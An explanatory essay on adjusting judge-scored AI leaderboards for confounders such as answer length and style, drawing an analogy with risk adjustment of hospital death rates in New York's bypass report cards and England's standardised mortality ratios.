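# Adjusting AI leaderboards for confounders, as hospital rankings are adjusted for case mix

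## What leaderboards and hospital rankings measure, and what adjustment does

A judge-scored leaderboard ranks AI models by having people or other AI models judge their answers. Much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a cover letter or advice about a lease, has no answer key, so the practical way to score a reply is to ask a judge whether it is better than another. But judges respond to more than the substance of an answer. They often prefer the longer of two answers, or the one with headings and bullet points, so a model can rank higher by writing that way. Some leaderboards now correct for this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of an outcome is associated with each of several factors. Health authorities have corrected hospital death rates in a similar way for decades, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths however good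 its doctors are. Statisticians call that correction risk adjustment.

The best-known judge-scored leaderboard belongs to Arena, a company that grew out of a university project. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

### How votes become scores

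*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure under the site's original name. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting before voting if the first answers are not enough to decide. The site asks for a comparison because visitors share no marking scheme, so one visitor's seven out of ten may be another's five. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

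Counting wins would not be enough, since the models do not all face the same opponents. A model that wins 70% of its battles against weak opposition may well be worse than one that wins half its battles against the strongest. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor a single strength, s, and letting the difference between two strengths determine the chance of a win:

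P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning the vote. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every strength changes none of them.

Arena reports strengths on a scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one:

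P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", and it is. (The 400 goes with powers of ten. To convert a strength from the first formula, which uses powers of e, one multiplies by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and then adds 1,000.)

If model A wins 60 of 100 battles against model B, its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats C by the same margin, A is rated about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 69%, even if A and C have never been compared. But voters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of single scores fits all three results.

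On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. That 34-point gap gives the leader a predicted win rate of 55% against the fifteenth model. The 7-point gap between first and second place gives 51%. A voter habit that made a model win 60 times in 100 against an otherwise equal one would add about twice the 34-point gap to its score.

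Each score comes with a confidence interval and what Arena calls a rank spread, the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. In one table, Arena gave a Google model a score of 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes, with a spread from first to third, and an Anthropic model 1,507 ± 6 on 15,793 votes, with a spread from third to tenth. These intervals reflect chance variation in which prompts and voters turned up, so a prejudice shared by every voter would not widen them.

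Two decisions in the calculation are already adjustments of a sort. The first was to replace Elo ratings with the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. Elo, the chess system, updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players whose skill changes. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, justifies the switch on the grounds that most released models don't change. After the switch, the order of the votes no longer mattered, and a tie counted as half a win and half a loss. The second decision was to correct for how often each pair of models is compared. Chiang and colleagues showed closely matched pairs more often, because those need more votes to separate, and then weighted each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so that the scores refer to an even schedule of opponents. Uneven numbers of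 comparisons can still cause problems. Michigan Engineering (2025) described a test of rating systems on two crowdsourced datasets in which Bradley-Terry predicted held-out results accurately only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, which is used in e-sports, worked better with uneven numbers.

### Case mix and expected deaths

Case mix is the make-up of the patients a hospital treats, by age, illness and severity. Patients are not assigned to hospitals at random, so case mix can differ between them. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011), which gives guidelines for the Nordic registers of joint replacements, suggests that severe cases may be more likely to end up at university hospitals. Those hospitals would then show worse results than others even if the care were identical.

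In a hypothetical country, 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die. Hospital A treats mostly low-risk patients and hospital B mostly high-risk ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 200 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths | 36 | 75 |
| Crude death rate | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Expected deaths | 16 + 20 = 36 | 4 + 80 = 84 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.89 |

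Judged by crude death rates, B looks twice as dangerous as A. A hospital's expected deaths are the number it would have had if its patients had died at the national rates. For B, that is 2% of 200 patients plus 10% of 800, or 84. B had 75 deaths, so its observed-to-expected ratio, actual deaths divided by expected deaths, is 0.89. That is about 11% fewer deaths than it would have had with average care. A did exactly as well as average.

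The ratio is also called the standardised mortality ratio. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, write it as Σnp / Σne, where the sums run over groups of patients with the same risk factors, n is the number of the hospital's patients in a group, p is the hospital's own death rate in that group and e is the expected rate. This method, indirect standardisation, compares each hospital's deaths with the deaths expected if its own patients had received average care. Direct standardisation instead applies each hospital's rates to one common population, which requires knowing how many of its deaths occurred in each risk group. Suppose A lost 16 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients, and B lost 3 and 72. Then A's death rates are 2% and 10%, and B's are 1.5% and 9%. In a common population with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients, A would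 lose 6.0% and B 5.25%.

The direct method estimates which hospital would do better with the same patients, which is what most readers of a league table want to know. But it needs a reliable death rate for every group in every hospital, and B's low-risk rate is based on three deaths. The indirect method needs only each hospital's total deaths, but it weights each hospital's ratio by that hospital's own patients, so two hospitals' ratios are not strictly comparable.

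Real risk adjustment has more than two groups. A regression estimates each patient's probability of death from age, diagnosis and other recorded conditions, and a hospital's expected deaths are the sum of its patients' probabilities. The reference rates may come from an outside dataset or from the hospitals being compared. In the second case, a large hospital influences the rates it is compared against, and Roessler and colleagues show that its ratio of observed to expected deaths moves towards 1 as it grows, even if its care doesn't change.

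Adjustment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. It would remove the whole effect of case mix only if the hospital had recorded every factor that predicts the outcome, which hospitals seldom do. Ranstam and colleagues, who make this point, expect some distortion to remain after any adjustment. They also warn especially about ranks. In a simulation using the Swedish hip register, misrecording 2–3% of outcomes barely changed hospitals' rates of repeat surgery but greatly changed their ranks, because the rates were so similar. Arena's scores near the top are also close together.

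### Confounders, mediators and over-adjustment

In the worked example, we assumed that the correction should include a patient's risk on arrival. Some other variables should be left out, and a causal diagram helps to show which variables belong. Each arrow below runs from a cause to its effect.

```
patient's illness --> hospital --> care given --> death or survival
        |                                                 ^
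        +-------------------------------------------------+
```

The patient's illness is a confounder because it affects both which hospital treats the patient and whether the patient survives. Without adjustment, it makes hospitals that attract very ill patients look worse than they are. The care given is a mediator, meaning that the hospital affects it and it affects the outcome. Everything a hospital does well or badly affects the patient through this care.

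Adjusting for a mediator removes real differences in quality, which is called over-adjustment. Suppose hospitals C and D each treat 1,000 patients who arrive in identical condition. Patients who catch an infection on the ward die at a rate of 20%, and the rest at 2%. At C, 50 patients catch an infection, and 29 of the 1,000 die. At D, where hygiene is poor, 200 catch one and 56 of the 1,000 die. If the statistician treats infection as a risk factor, the expected deaths are 29 for C and 56 for D. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is then 1.00 for both, which hides D's 27 extra deaths. If the statistician doesn't adjust for infection, the expected number is the average, 42.5 for each hospital, and the ratios are 0.68 for C and 1.32 for D.

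An infection that a patient already had on arrival belongs to case mix, and leaving it out of the adjustment would be unfair to the hospital. The word in the patient's record may be the same for an infection acquired in the hospital, so the decision to adjust depends on when the condition arose and what caused it. It shouldn't depend on how strongly the condition predicts death, since confounders and mediators can both predict death very well.

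### The same diagram for a leaderboard

On a leaderboard, the model corresponds to the hospital, its answer to the care, and the vote to the outcome. The prompt and the voter together correspond to the patient.

```
prompt and voter --> model --> answer --> vote
        |                                  ^
        +----------------------------------+
```

A leaderboard's case mix is therefore the mix of prompts and voters for each model. It can differ between models even on a site that picks models at random, because models are added and removed while the site's users change. This may have happened in 2023, when LMSYS offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 one after the other, and the older scored 1,201 and the newer 1,152. Perhaps users preferred the older version. But the users and their prompts might have changed in the meantime, and the older version had never been compared with the newer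 competitors. LMSYS put it back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. This is some evidence against the case-mix explanation, although 1,000 votes is not many.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) formalize the same structure in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that runs a chatbot.) They treat the prompt, X, as the confounder, the choice of model, A, as the treatment, as in a medical trial, and the judge's verdict, Y, as the outcome. Y(a) is the verdict that model a would have received on a given prompt, whether or not it was given that prompt, and the quantity of interest is the average of Y(a) over all the prompts. Logged results do not always show this average. If a company's software sends hard questions to its larger model and easy ones to the smaller, the larger model will look worse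 in the logs than it is, much as hospital B did in the table of crude death rates.

Their scheme has no separate place for the style of an answer. Style lies on the path from model to vote, because length and formatting are part of what the model produces. This is especially clear in a battle, where both models receive the same prompt from the same person. The prompt may call for a long answer, but it cannot by itself explain why one model wrote 600 words and the other 200.

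A strict reading of the hospital analogy rules out adjusting for length, because answer length results from the model, as ward infections result from the hospital's care. Yet leaderboards make this adjustment when they apply style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced as a correction for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Any justification for that correction must therefore rest on something other than the analogy with case mix.

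The justification for adjusting for style could come from the outcome being measured. Whether a patient dies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the hospital, so any feature of care that prevents deaths is good care. Votes are opinions, though, and voters may be swayed by things that don't benefit them. Adjusting for style would then correct a fault in the measurement. Some faults of this kind are clearly worth correcting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a correction for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left of the screen, a position that has nothing to do with the model's merit. Length is a harder case because it is part of the model's answer.

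### Bias of the judge, or part of quality

Model A, which wins 60 battles in 100 against B, might write longer answers, and the regression might estimate that the two would split the votes evenly if their answers were the same length. A would then lead by 70 points before adjustment and by none after it, which leaves open whether A is the better model.

On one reading, the 70 points reflect the judge's bias, and the adjusted figure of zero is the right one. Voters skim and mistake length for effort or knowledge, and few of them check the facts. A developer can lengthen a model's answers without making the model more capable, and a leaderboard that rewards longer answers will encourage this. Frauen and colleagues also treat length as a source of bias, listing a preference for wordy answers among the systematic biases of AI judges, along with favouring an answer for its position.

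On the other reading, the 70 points are part of quality. The longer answer may contain a warning that the shorter one left out, and numbered steps are easier to follow when someone is repairing a tap. Arena heads its text leaderboard with the question of which model is best at everyday chat, and for that purpose an answer that people find easier to use is a better answer. On this reading, removing the 70 points repeats the mistake with the infections, and 70 points is the right figure.

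Both readings can be true at once, for different prompts or different voters, which is a problem for a single correction. The regression estimates one average effect of length and applies it to padding and useful detail alike. It may also attribute to length effects that have other causes. If more capable models write longer answers because they have more to say, and win more often because of what those answers contain, a regression that can't separate ability from length will remove some of the effect of ability when it adjusts for length.

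The votes alone cannot show which reading is right, because both fit the same 60 wins in 100 and would fit 600,000 wins in a million just as well. Frauen and colleagues point out that when an AI judge favours long answers, the real benefit to users cannot be recovered without some unbiased human verdicts for comparison, and more judgments only make the biased estimate more precise. They propose checking a small sample of the AI judge's verdicts against trustworthy human ones. On a leaderboard where people vote, however, the human verdicts are the ones in doubt. Checking them would require another standard, such as the verdicts of experts who verify the facts in each answer, and using that standard would already give accuracy priority over ease of reading.

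## New York's report cards on heart surgeons

New York State began publishing death rates for heart surgery in December 1990. It ran into difficulties because the expected deaths depend on what hospitals record about their patients, and because surgeons could choose whom to operate on. It didn't have to correct for biased judges, since whether a patient died isn't a matter of opinion.

The operation was coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blockage in a heart artery. The state's Department of Health set up a registry of these operations in 1989, one of the first of its kind according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. The newspaper *Newsday* sued the state to obtain the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons. *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* reports that the suit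 ended in a compromise and that the state then passed a law defining what it would disclose. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) dates New York's first published figures for individual surgeons to 1992. Pennsylvania published its own hospital and surgeon rates that November.

### From patient records to a published rate

Hospitals send the state about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient needs dialysis. The state's statisticians fit a logistic regression to these records, which gives each patient a probability of death:

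P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is one of the patient's risk factors (1 for a patient on dialysis and 0 for anyone else, for instance), and each b is a weight that the computer estimates from all the state's patients. The curve is the same one that the Bradley-Terry model uses, with risk factors in place of the difference between two competitors' strengths. The state averages these probabilities to get a hospital's expected rate, and then calculates the published rate:

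risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) gives results for the 38 hospitals that performed bypasses in 2015, when the statewide death rate was 1.56%. The results for four of these hospitals show how the formula works.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Observed rate | Expected rate | Risk-adjusted rate | 95% confidence interval |
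|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian Columbia | 387 | 8 | 2.07% | 2.06% | 1.56% | 0.67–3.08% |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% | 1.26–4.82% |
| St. Peter's | 344 | 1 | 0.29% | 1.05% | 0.43% | 0.01–2.39% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60–27.43% |

Columbia and Buffalo General lost almost the same share of their patients. Columbia's patients were sicker, so its adjusted rate equals the state average, while Buffalo's is well above it. But Buffalo's interval includes the state average, as does every other hospital's except the one in Brooklyn. Even St. Peter's, with one death in 344 operations, may only have been lucky. The order of the 37 hospitals other than Brooklyn's is therefore uncertain even after adjustment.

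The department describes the adjusted rate as its best estimate of what a hospital's death rate would have been with the state's mix of patients. This slightly overstates what indirect standardisation provides, because it is true only if a hospital is better or worse than average by the same proportion at every level of risk, which may not be the case.

### The fall in deaths and the rise in recorded illness

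The early results looked excellent. In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, Hannan and colleagues (1994) followed 57,187 bypass patients at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals from 1989 through 1992. The observed death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

The death rate fell by 21% before adjustment and 41% after it, so the expected death rate must have risen by about a third. According to their records, the patients of 1992 were much sicker than those of 1989. Surgeons may really have been operating on sicker patients and losing fewer of them, or hospitals may have been recording more illness in similar patients.

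Green and Wintfeld (1995) reported in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991. The recorded share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and with kidney failure from 0.4% to 2.8%. The patients themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in two years. Risk-adjusted mortality fell by 41%, and Green and Wintfeld estimated that changes in recording accounted for (coincidentally) 41% of that fall, leaving more than half to be explained by something else.

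Recording more risk factors raises a hospital's expected death rate, the denominator of the formula, and so lowers its adjusted rate. If a hospital with Buffalo General's figures began recording every case of lung disease and its expected rate rose by half, from 1.25% to 1.88%, its adjusted rate would fall from 2.62% to about 1.75%, even though the same ten patients had died.

Statisticians call this upcoding, but it needn't involve lying. In 1989 a surgeon had little reason to write down a mild lung condition that didn't affect the operation. Once such conditions counted towards surgeons' ratings, surgeons had a reason to record them, and the records may have become more accurate. Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, argues that documentation and the severity of patients' illness affect a hospital's observed-to-expected ratio more than the quality of its care does. His spreadsheet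 lists the diagnoses that become more common as a hospital's patients move into higher risk categories, so that the hospital can teach its doctors to document them. He concedes that the list could also encourage hospitals to record conditions that patients don't have.

More complete records can make comparisons between hospitals more accurate but comparisons between years less accurate. If every hospital begins to record mild cases of lung disease, the average recorded case becomes less serious, and the disease will get less weight in a newly fitted regression. Hospitals that record equally thoroughly can then be compared fairly. A trend from 1989 to 1992 can still be misleading, because it compares patients with sparse records to patients with full ones. Hospitals have more incentive to record diagnoses when the diagnoses also determine what they are paid, as in Medicare, the federal health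 insurance for Americans over 65.

Crude death rates offer a check on the improvement, since nobody can change them by adding diagnoses. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) used Medicare data to make this check in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling on access*. Between 1987 and 1992, the unadjusted death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's elderly patients and by 19% nationwide. So New York improved faster than the country, unless its surgeons had begun to operate on healthier people.

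It is less clear that publication caused the improvement. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which published no such results, and found a similar decline in mortality there. New York's hospitals also received their results privately and used them to review their own work. *Cardiac surgery report cards* (Shahian and colleagues, 2001) considered it unclear whether public disclosure or this kind of internal effort caused the improvement. Better evidence for such programmes comes from New Jersey. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan) compared regions between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey was the only one that started a programme in those years, and the only one where risk-adjusted mortality fell significantly. But this is only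 one state, and its programme may also have worked through private feedback.

Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, found that the ratings predicted how later patients would fare. People who chose a top-rated hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. Few people seem to have used the ratings to choose, since good ratings did not increase market share. But surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after a report came out, which would lower the state's death rate even if no individual surgeon improved.

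### Which patients reached surgery

Surgeons can also improve a rating by declining patients whose risk the regression underestimates, because they can see things about a patient that the registry doesn't contain. If the regression measured every patient's risk correctly, declining patients wouldn't help on average, because a very sick patient would add as much to expected deaths as to actual ones.

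Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Ninety have a 1% chance of dying in surgery, and the registry's estimate for them is correct. The other ten have a 10% chance, but the registry's estimate, based on their records, is 5%. If the surgeon operates on everyone, there will be on average 1.9 deaths against 1.4 expected, a ratio of 1.36. If the surgeon declines the ten, there will be 0.9 deaths against 0.9 expected, and the ratio improves to 1.00. But if the ten have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, two of them will die on average, so declining them improves the surgeon's rating while raising total deaths among the 100 patients from 1.9 to 2.9.

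Dranove and colleagues give two more reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients, even if the registry misses nothing. First, poor and good surgeons may differ mainly in their results on difficult cases, so a poor surgeon who takes only easy ones is hard to tell from a good one. Second, a surgeon with 100 patients might expect one or two deaths a year, so a single unlucky death can move the surgeon a long way down the list. A cautious surgeon may fear such a fall more than they value an equally large rise from good luck.

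Many doctors said they responded this way. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. In the survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Surveys like this can't show how many patients went without an operation, and doctors who disliked the reports had a reason to describe them as harmful.

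If New York's surgeons were turning patients away, some of those patients might have gone to other states. *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery* (Omoigui and colleagues, 1996) found that the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart centre in Ohio, received more bypass patients from New York after the reporting programme began, and that these patients were sicker than its others. But a famous hospital can attract more patients for other reasons, and its records leave out patients who went elsewhere. Peterson and colleagues looked at all elderly New Yorkers who had a bypass and found that the share who had it in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. They also found that New Yorkers who had a heart attack became more likely to get a bypass. This is good evidence against a general increase in patients leaving the state, but it doesn't rule out that the sickest patients left more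 often while the others stayed.

The study by Dranove and colleagues is the strongest on this question because it follows patients whom surgeons could not select. Heart attacks are emergencies, so patients nearly always go to whichever hospital is nearby. Publishing bypass results should therefore have little effect on who is admitted with a heart attack, although it may well affect who then gets a bypass. The researchers used Medicare records of about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in other states from the change in New York and Pennsylvania over the same period after publication, and they attribute the remainder to the report cards. They measured prior illness by hospital spending on the patient in the year before, which does not depend on the risk factors that surgeons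 report to the state.

Bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients. Between 1990 and 1994 the patients' average prior spending fell by 7%, from $4,850 to $4,511, while in the other states it hardly changed. In the full regressions, the patients' prior illness fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall, so the change came from how patients were chosen for surgery, not from better health in the population.

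The chance that a heart attack patient would get a bypass within a year rose from a base of 13.1% by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on when one assumes New York's reports took effect. This agrees with what Peterson and colleagues found. But all of the increase went to patients who had not been in hospital during the year before. Patients who had been in hospital were sicker, and their rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from a base of 8.8%.

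The healthier patients gained little from the extra operations, and the sicker ones did worse than before. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more among the sicker patients than among the healthier ones, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point more. Among all heart attack patients, the share who died within a year rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Hospital spending rose by around 3 to 4%.

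Dranove and colleagues then applied the same method to bypass patients only, as earlier researchers had. Deaths within a year now appeared to have fallen by about one percentage point. They had found no such improvement in the same states and years when they counted everyone who might have needed the surgery.

The size of the harm is uncertain. Only two states had these reports, and anything else that changed in those states in the early 1990s could have affected the estimates. When the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the shift towards healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones remained, but the rise in spending was no longer significant. The increase in heart failure is also large for the measured change in treatment, since losing fewer than two angioplasties per hundred patients would hardly cause two more readmissions per hundred. Dranove and colleagues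 suggest that delays in treatment and other changes they couldn't observe contributed. Their data end in 1994, so they could have missed benefits that might come later as weak surgeons leave and others improve. They did find one early benefit, which was that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them.

Report cards can do further harm if doctors use a patient's appearance to guess at risks that the registry leaves out. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* reviews a study by Werner and colleagues (2005), which found that the gap in bypass rates between white patients and black and Hispanic patients widened in New York after publication, by 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points relative to states without reports.

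### Audits and exclusions

New York guards against both problems. To detect upcoding, the state looks for hospitals that report a risk factor unusually often, compares the registry with its other databases, and reviews the medical records of a sample of patients. A hospital with serious errors has to correct its data and accept further monitoring. The state also uses official death records to count deaths within 30 days of surgery, even after the patient has gone home. Otherwise a hospital could improve its rate by discharging dying patients early.

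Reviewers can check whether a patient who had surgery also had lung disease, but they can't find patients whom surgeons turned away, because the registry only includes people who had surgery. To discourage such refusals, the state has since 2006 left out of its public reports patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low because the heart is failing. The New York State Department of Health explains that surgery may be the best chance for some of these patients, that the registry doesn't always capture how great their risk is, and that surgeons should be able to accept them without fear for their ratings. The exclusion removed 610 operations from the 2013–2015 data, 1% of the total.

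The rule is sensible for a small group. But a death is now left out of a surgeon's rating if the patient met the definition of shock, so reviewers have to check that definition as carefully as any risk factor. Very sick patients who are not in shock still count. Doctors may also stay cautious after the rules change. A 2019 study, *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock*, found that shock patients in states with public reporting were less likely to get a mechanical pump to support the heart. Its data stop in 2011, and states differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that risk-averse habits have outlasted major changes of policy.

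Even deciding which refusals are wrong is difficult. The department lists among the programme's successes that hospitals have "refined patient criteria", and refusing to operate is good medicine if surgery would probably kill the patient. The registry records neither these refusals nor those made to protect a surgeon's rating, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Dranove and colleagues propose reports that cover everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had a procedure. If a hospital declined to operate on a heart attack patient who then died, the death would still count in its rating. The rating would be less specific, because the survival of heart attack patients depends on the emergency room and the cardiologists as well as on the surgeon. AI developers can also respond to a ranking, by tuning a model to win votes, but they can't turn away difficult prompts on a site that assigns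 them.

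## England's hospital mortality ratios

New York's report cards covered a single operation, and hospitals kept special records for them. In England, analysts tried to rate whole hospitals from routine data on every admission, using the hospital standardised mortality ratio. The dispute over this ratio showed that an adjustment can make a comparison less fair.

Brian Jarman, a doctor and professor at Imperial College London, developed the ratio in the 1990s. He also sat on the panel of an inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, where officials had failed to react to evidence of a very high death rate. From 2001 a company called Dr Foster published the ratios of named hospitals every year. The method came from the Dr Foster Unit, a research group Jarman had founded at Imperial.

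*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes how the ratios were calculated. The calculation covered 56 diagnosis groups that accounted for 80% of hospital deaths. For each group, a logistic regression estimated a patient's probability of death from age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation, the number of emergency admissions in the past year, and whether this admission was an emergency. It also used admission to a palliative care specialty and the Charlson index, a score from 0 to 6 for the patient's other illnesses. The published figure was the hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, so a hospital with as many deaths as expected scored 100.

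The table shows 2005–06 figures for three trusts (organisations that run public hospitals) in the West Midlands.

| Trust | Admissions | Deaths | Crude death rate | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire | 41,192 | 1,485 | 3.6% | 1,672.5 | 88.8 |
| Sandwell and West Birmingham | 33,995 | 2,062 | 6.1% | 1,996.2 | 103.3 |
| Mid Staffordshire | 14,073 | 878 | 6.2% | 698.6 | 125.7 |

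About the same share of patients died at Sandwell and Mid Staffordshire. But Mid Staffordshire's patients were recorded as less ill, so its mortality ratio was much higher.

### The warning at Mid Staffordshire

In April 2007 Dr Foster published a ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire. The trust's managers blamed it mainly on incomplete coding (the work of turning doctors' notes into standard diagnosis codes). When coding is incomplete, the number of expected deaths is lower. They also pointed out that only 1.94% of all the trust's patients had died, against 2.02% nationally. This shouldn't have reassured anyone, because a hospital whose patients are less seriously ill ought to have a lower crude death rate.

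The regional health authority accepted the trust's assurances and commissioned researchers at the University of Birmingham to examine Dr Foster's method. Meanwhile the Healthcare Commission, which then regulated hospitals, was receiving complaints from local people and statistical alerts about deaths from particular conditions at the trust. It announced an investigation in March 2008, and poor care turned out to be endemic in the emergency department and on some wards. A public inquiry later concluded that the argument about statistics had distracted officials from protecting patients. The inquiry also heard that the trust's ratio had been high in almost every quarter since 1996.

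So the high ratio had been a correct warning. But the Birmingham researchers, Mohammed and colleagues, had good reasons to distrust the ratio. They published their paper in March 2009, the same month as the commission's report.

### The constant risk fallacy

A risk model gives each risk factor one weight for the whole country, which assumes that an emergency admission, for example, carries the same risk in every hospital. In 2007 Jon Nicholl, a health researcher at the University of Sheffield, called this the constant risk fallacy.

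The assumption fails when hospitals record illness differently. In an example by Mohammed and colleagues, two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of illness and give identical care, and each loses 1,500 of its 7,000 patients. One hospital records every illness, so its expected deaths are also 1,500 and its ratio is 100. The other leaves out many illnesses, so 2,283 of its patients appear to be at the lowest level and only 200 at the highest. Its expected deaths fall to 743, and its ratio is 202. The crude death rates were correctly equal, but the adjustment made the second hospital look about twice as deadly. If both had left out illnesses to the same degree, the adjustment would have been incomplete but still better than none.

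The assumption can also fail when every record is accurate. Some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. The model overestimates these patients' risk of death because it treats them as typical emergencies, who are gravely ill. A hospital that admits many of them therefore has too many expected deaths and too low a ratio.

Mohammed and colleagues offer a simple rule for spotting such variables, which is to ask whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age and sex would stay the same, but the Charlson index might not. (Leaderboards that adjust for style have a related problem if the effect of style differs by task.)

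They then tested Dr Foster's model on about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals between April 2005 and October 2007. The hospitals' ratios ranged from 88 at North Staffordshire to 143 at George Eliot Hospital, and Mid Staffordshire was one of the four. The test was a second regression on top of the first:

log-odds of death = log-odds predicted by Dr Foster's model + h + c × x

Here x is a risk factor, h is the hospital's overall departure from the prediction, and c is the extra effect of the risk factor in that hospital. If the factor carries the same risk everywhere, c is zero. Statisticians call a nonzero c an interaction between the hospital and the factor.

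| Risk factor | Change in the odds of death beyond the model's allowance |
|---|---|
| Sex, deprivation | No significant change |
| Age | About 1% per ten years, significant in one year |
| Emergency admissions in the past year | 6–10% higher per admission at the three hospitals with high ratios, in one year |
| Charlson index | From 8% lower to 7% higher per point |
| Emergency admission | 38% to 355% higher |

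Over the full six points of the Charlson index, the odds of death ranged from 39% lower to 50% higher than the model predicted. Differences in how the hospitals coded diagnoses probably explain much of this. North Staffordshire, which had the best ratio, also recorded the most diagnoses per patient and had the highest average Charlson score, but its crude death rate and lengths of stay did not suggest sicker patients. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over the years, the interaction shrank until it was no longer significant. The adjustment may therefore have widened the gap between North Staffordshire and the others.

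The explanation for emergency admissions is weaker. Mohammed and colleagues point to emergency patients who left the same day. These made up between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency patients, depending on the hospital and year, and 4.6% of them died, against 10.7% of those who stayed longer. But at those death rates, raising the same-day share from 10.4% to 20.4% would lower a hospital's average emergency death rate only from about 10.1% to 9.5%, which is far too little to explain the largest interaction, 355% at Mid Staffordshire. Mohammed and colleagues concede that an interaction can also come from worse care for one kind of patient, which the ratio should reflect, and that no statistical method can distinguish these causes. Worse care is a plausible cause at a hospital with a bad emergency department.

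In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied for the Dr Foster Unit that the example with the ratio of 202 was extreme and artificial, and that what mattered was how much poor coding changed real ratios. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* cites a graph from the unit's response to its critics, in which hospitals that recorded 2.5 codes per patient had ratios about 15 to 20 points higher than those that recorded 5.5 to 6. That difference is a large part of the gap between 100 and 127. But the graph shows only a correlation, and hospitals that keep poor records may also give poor care.

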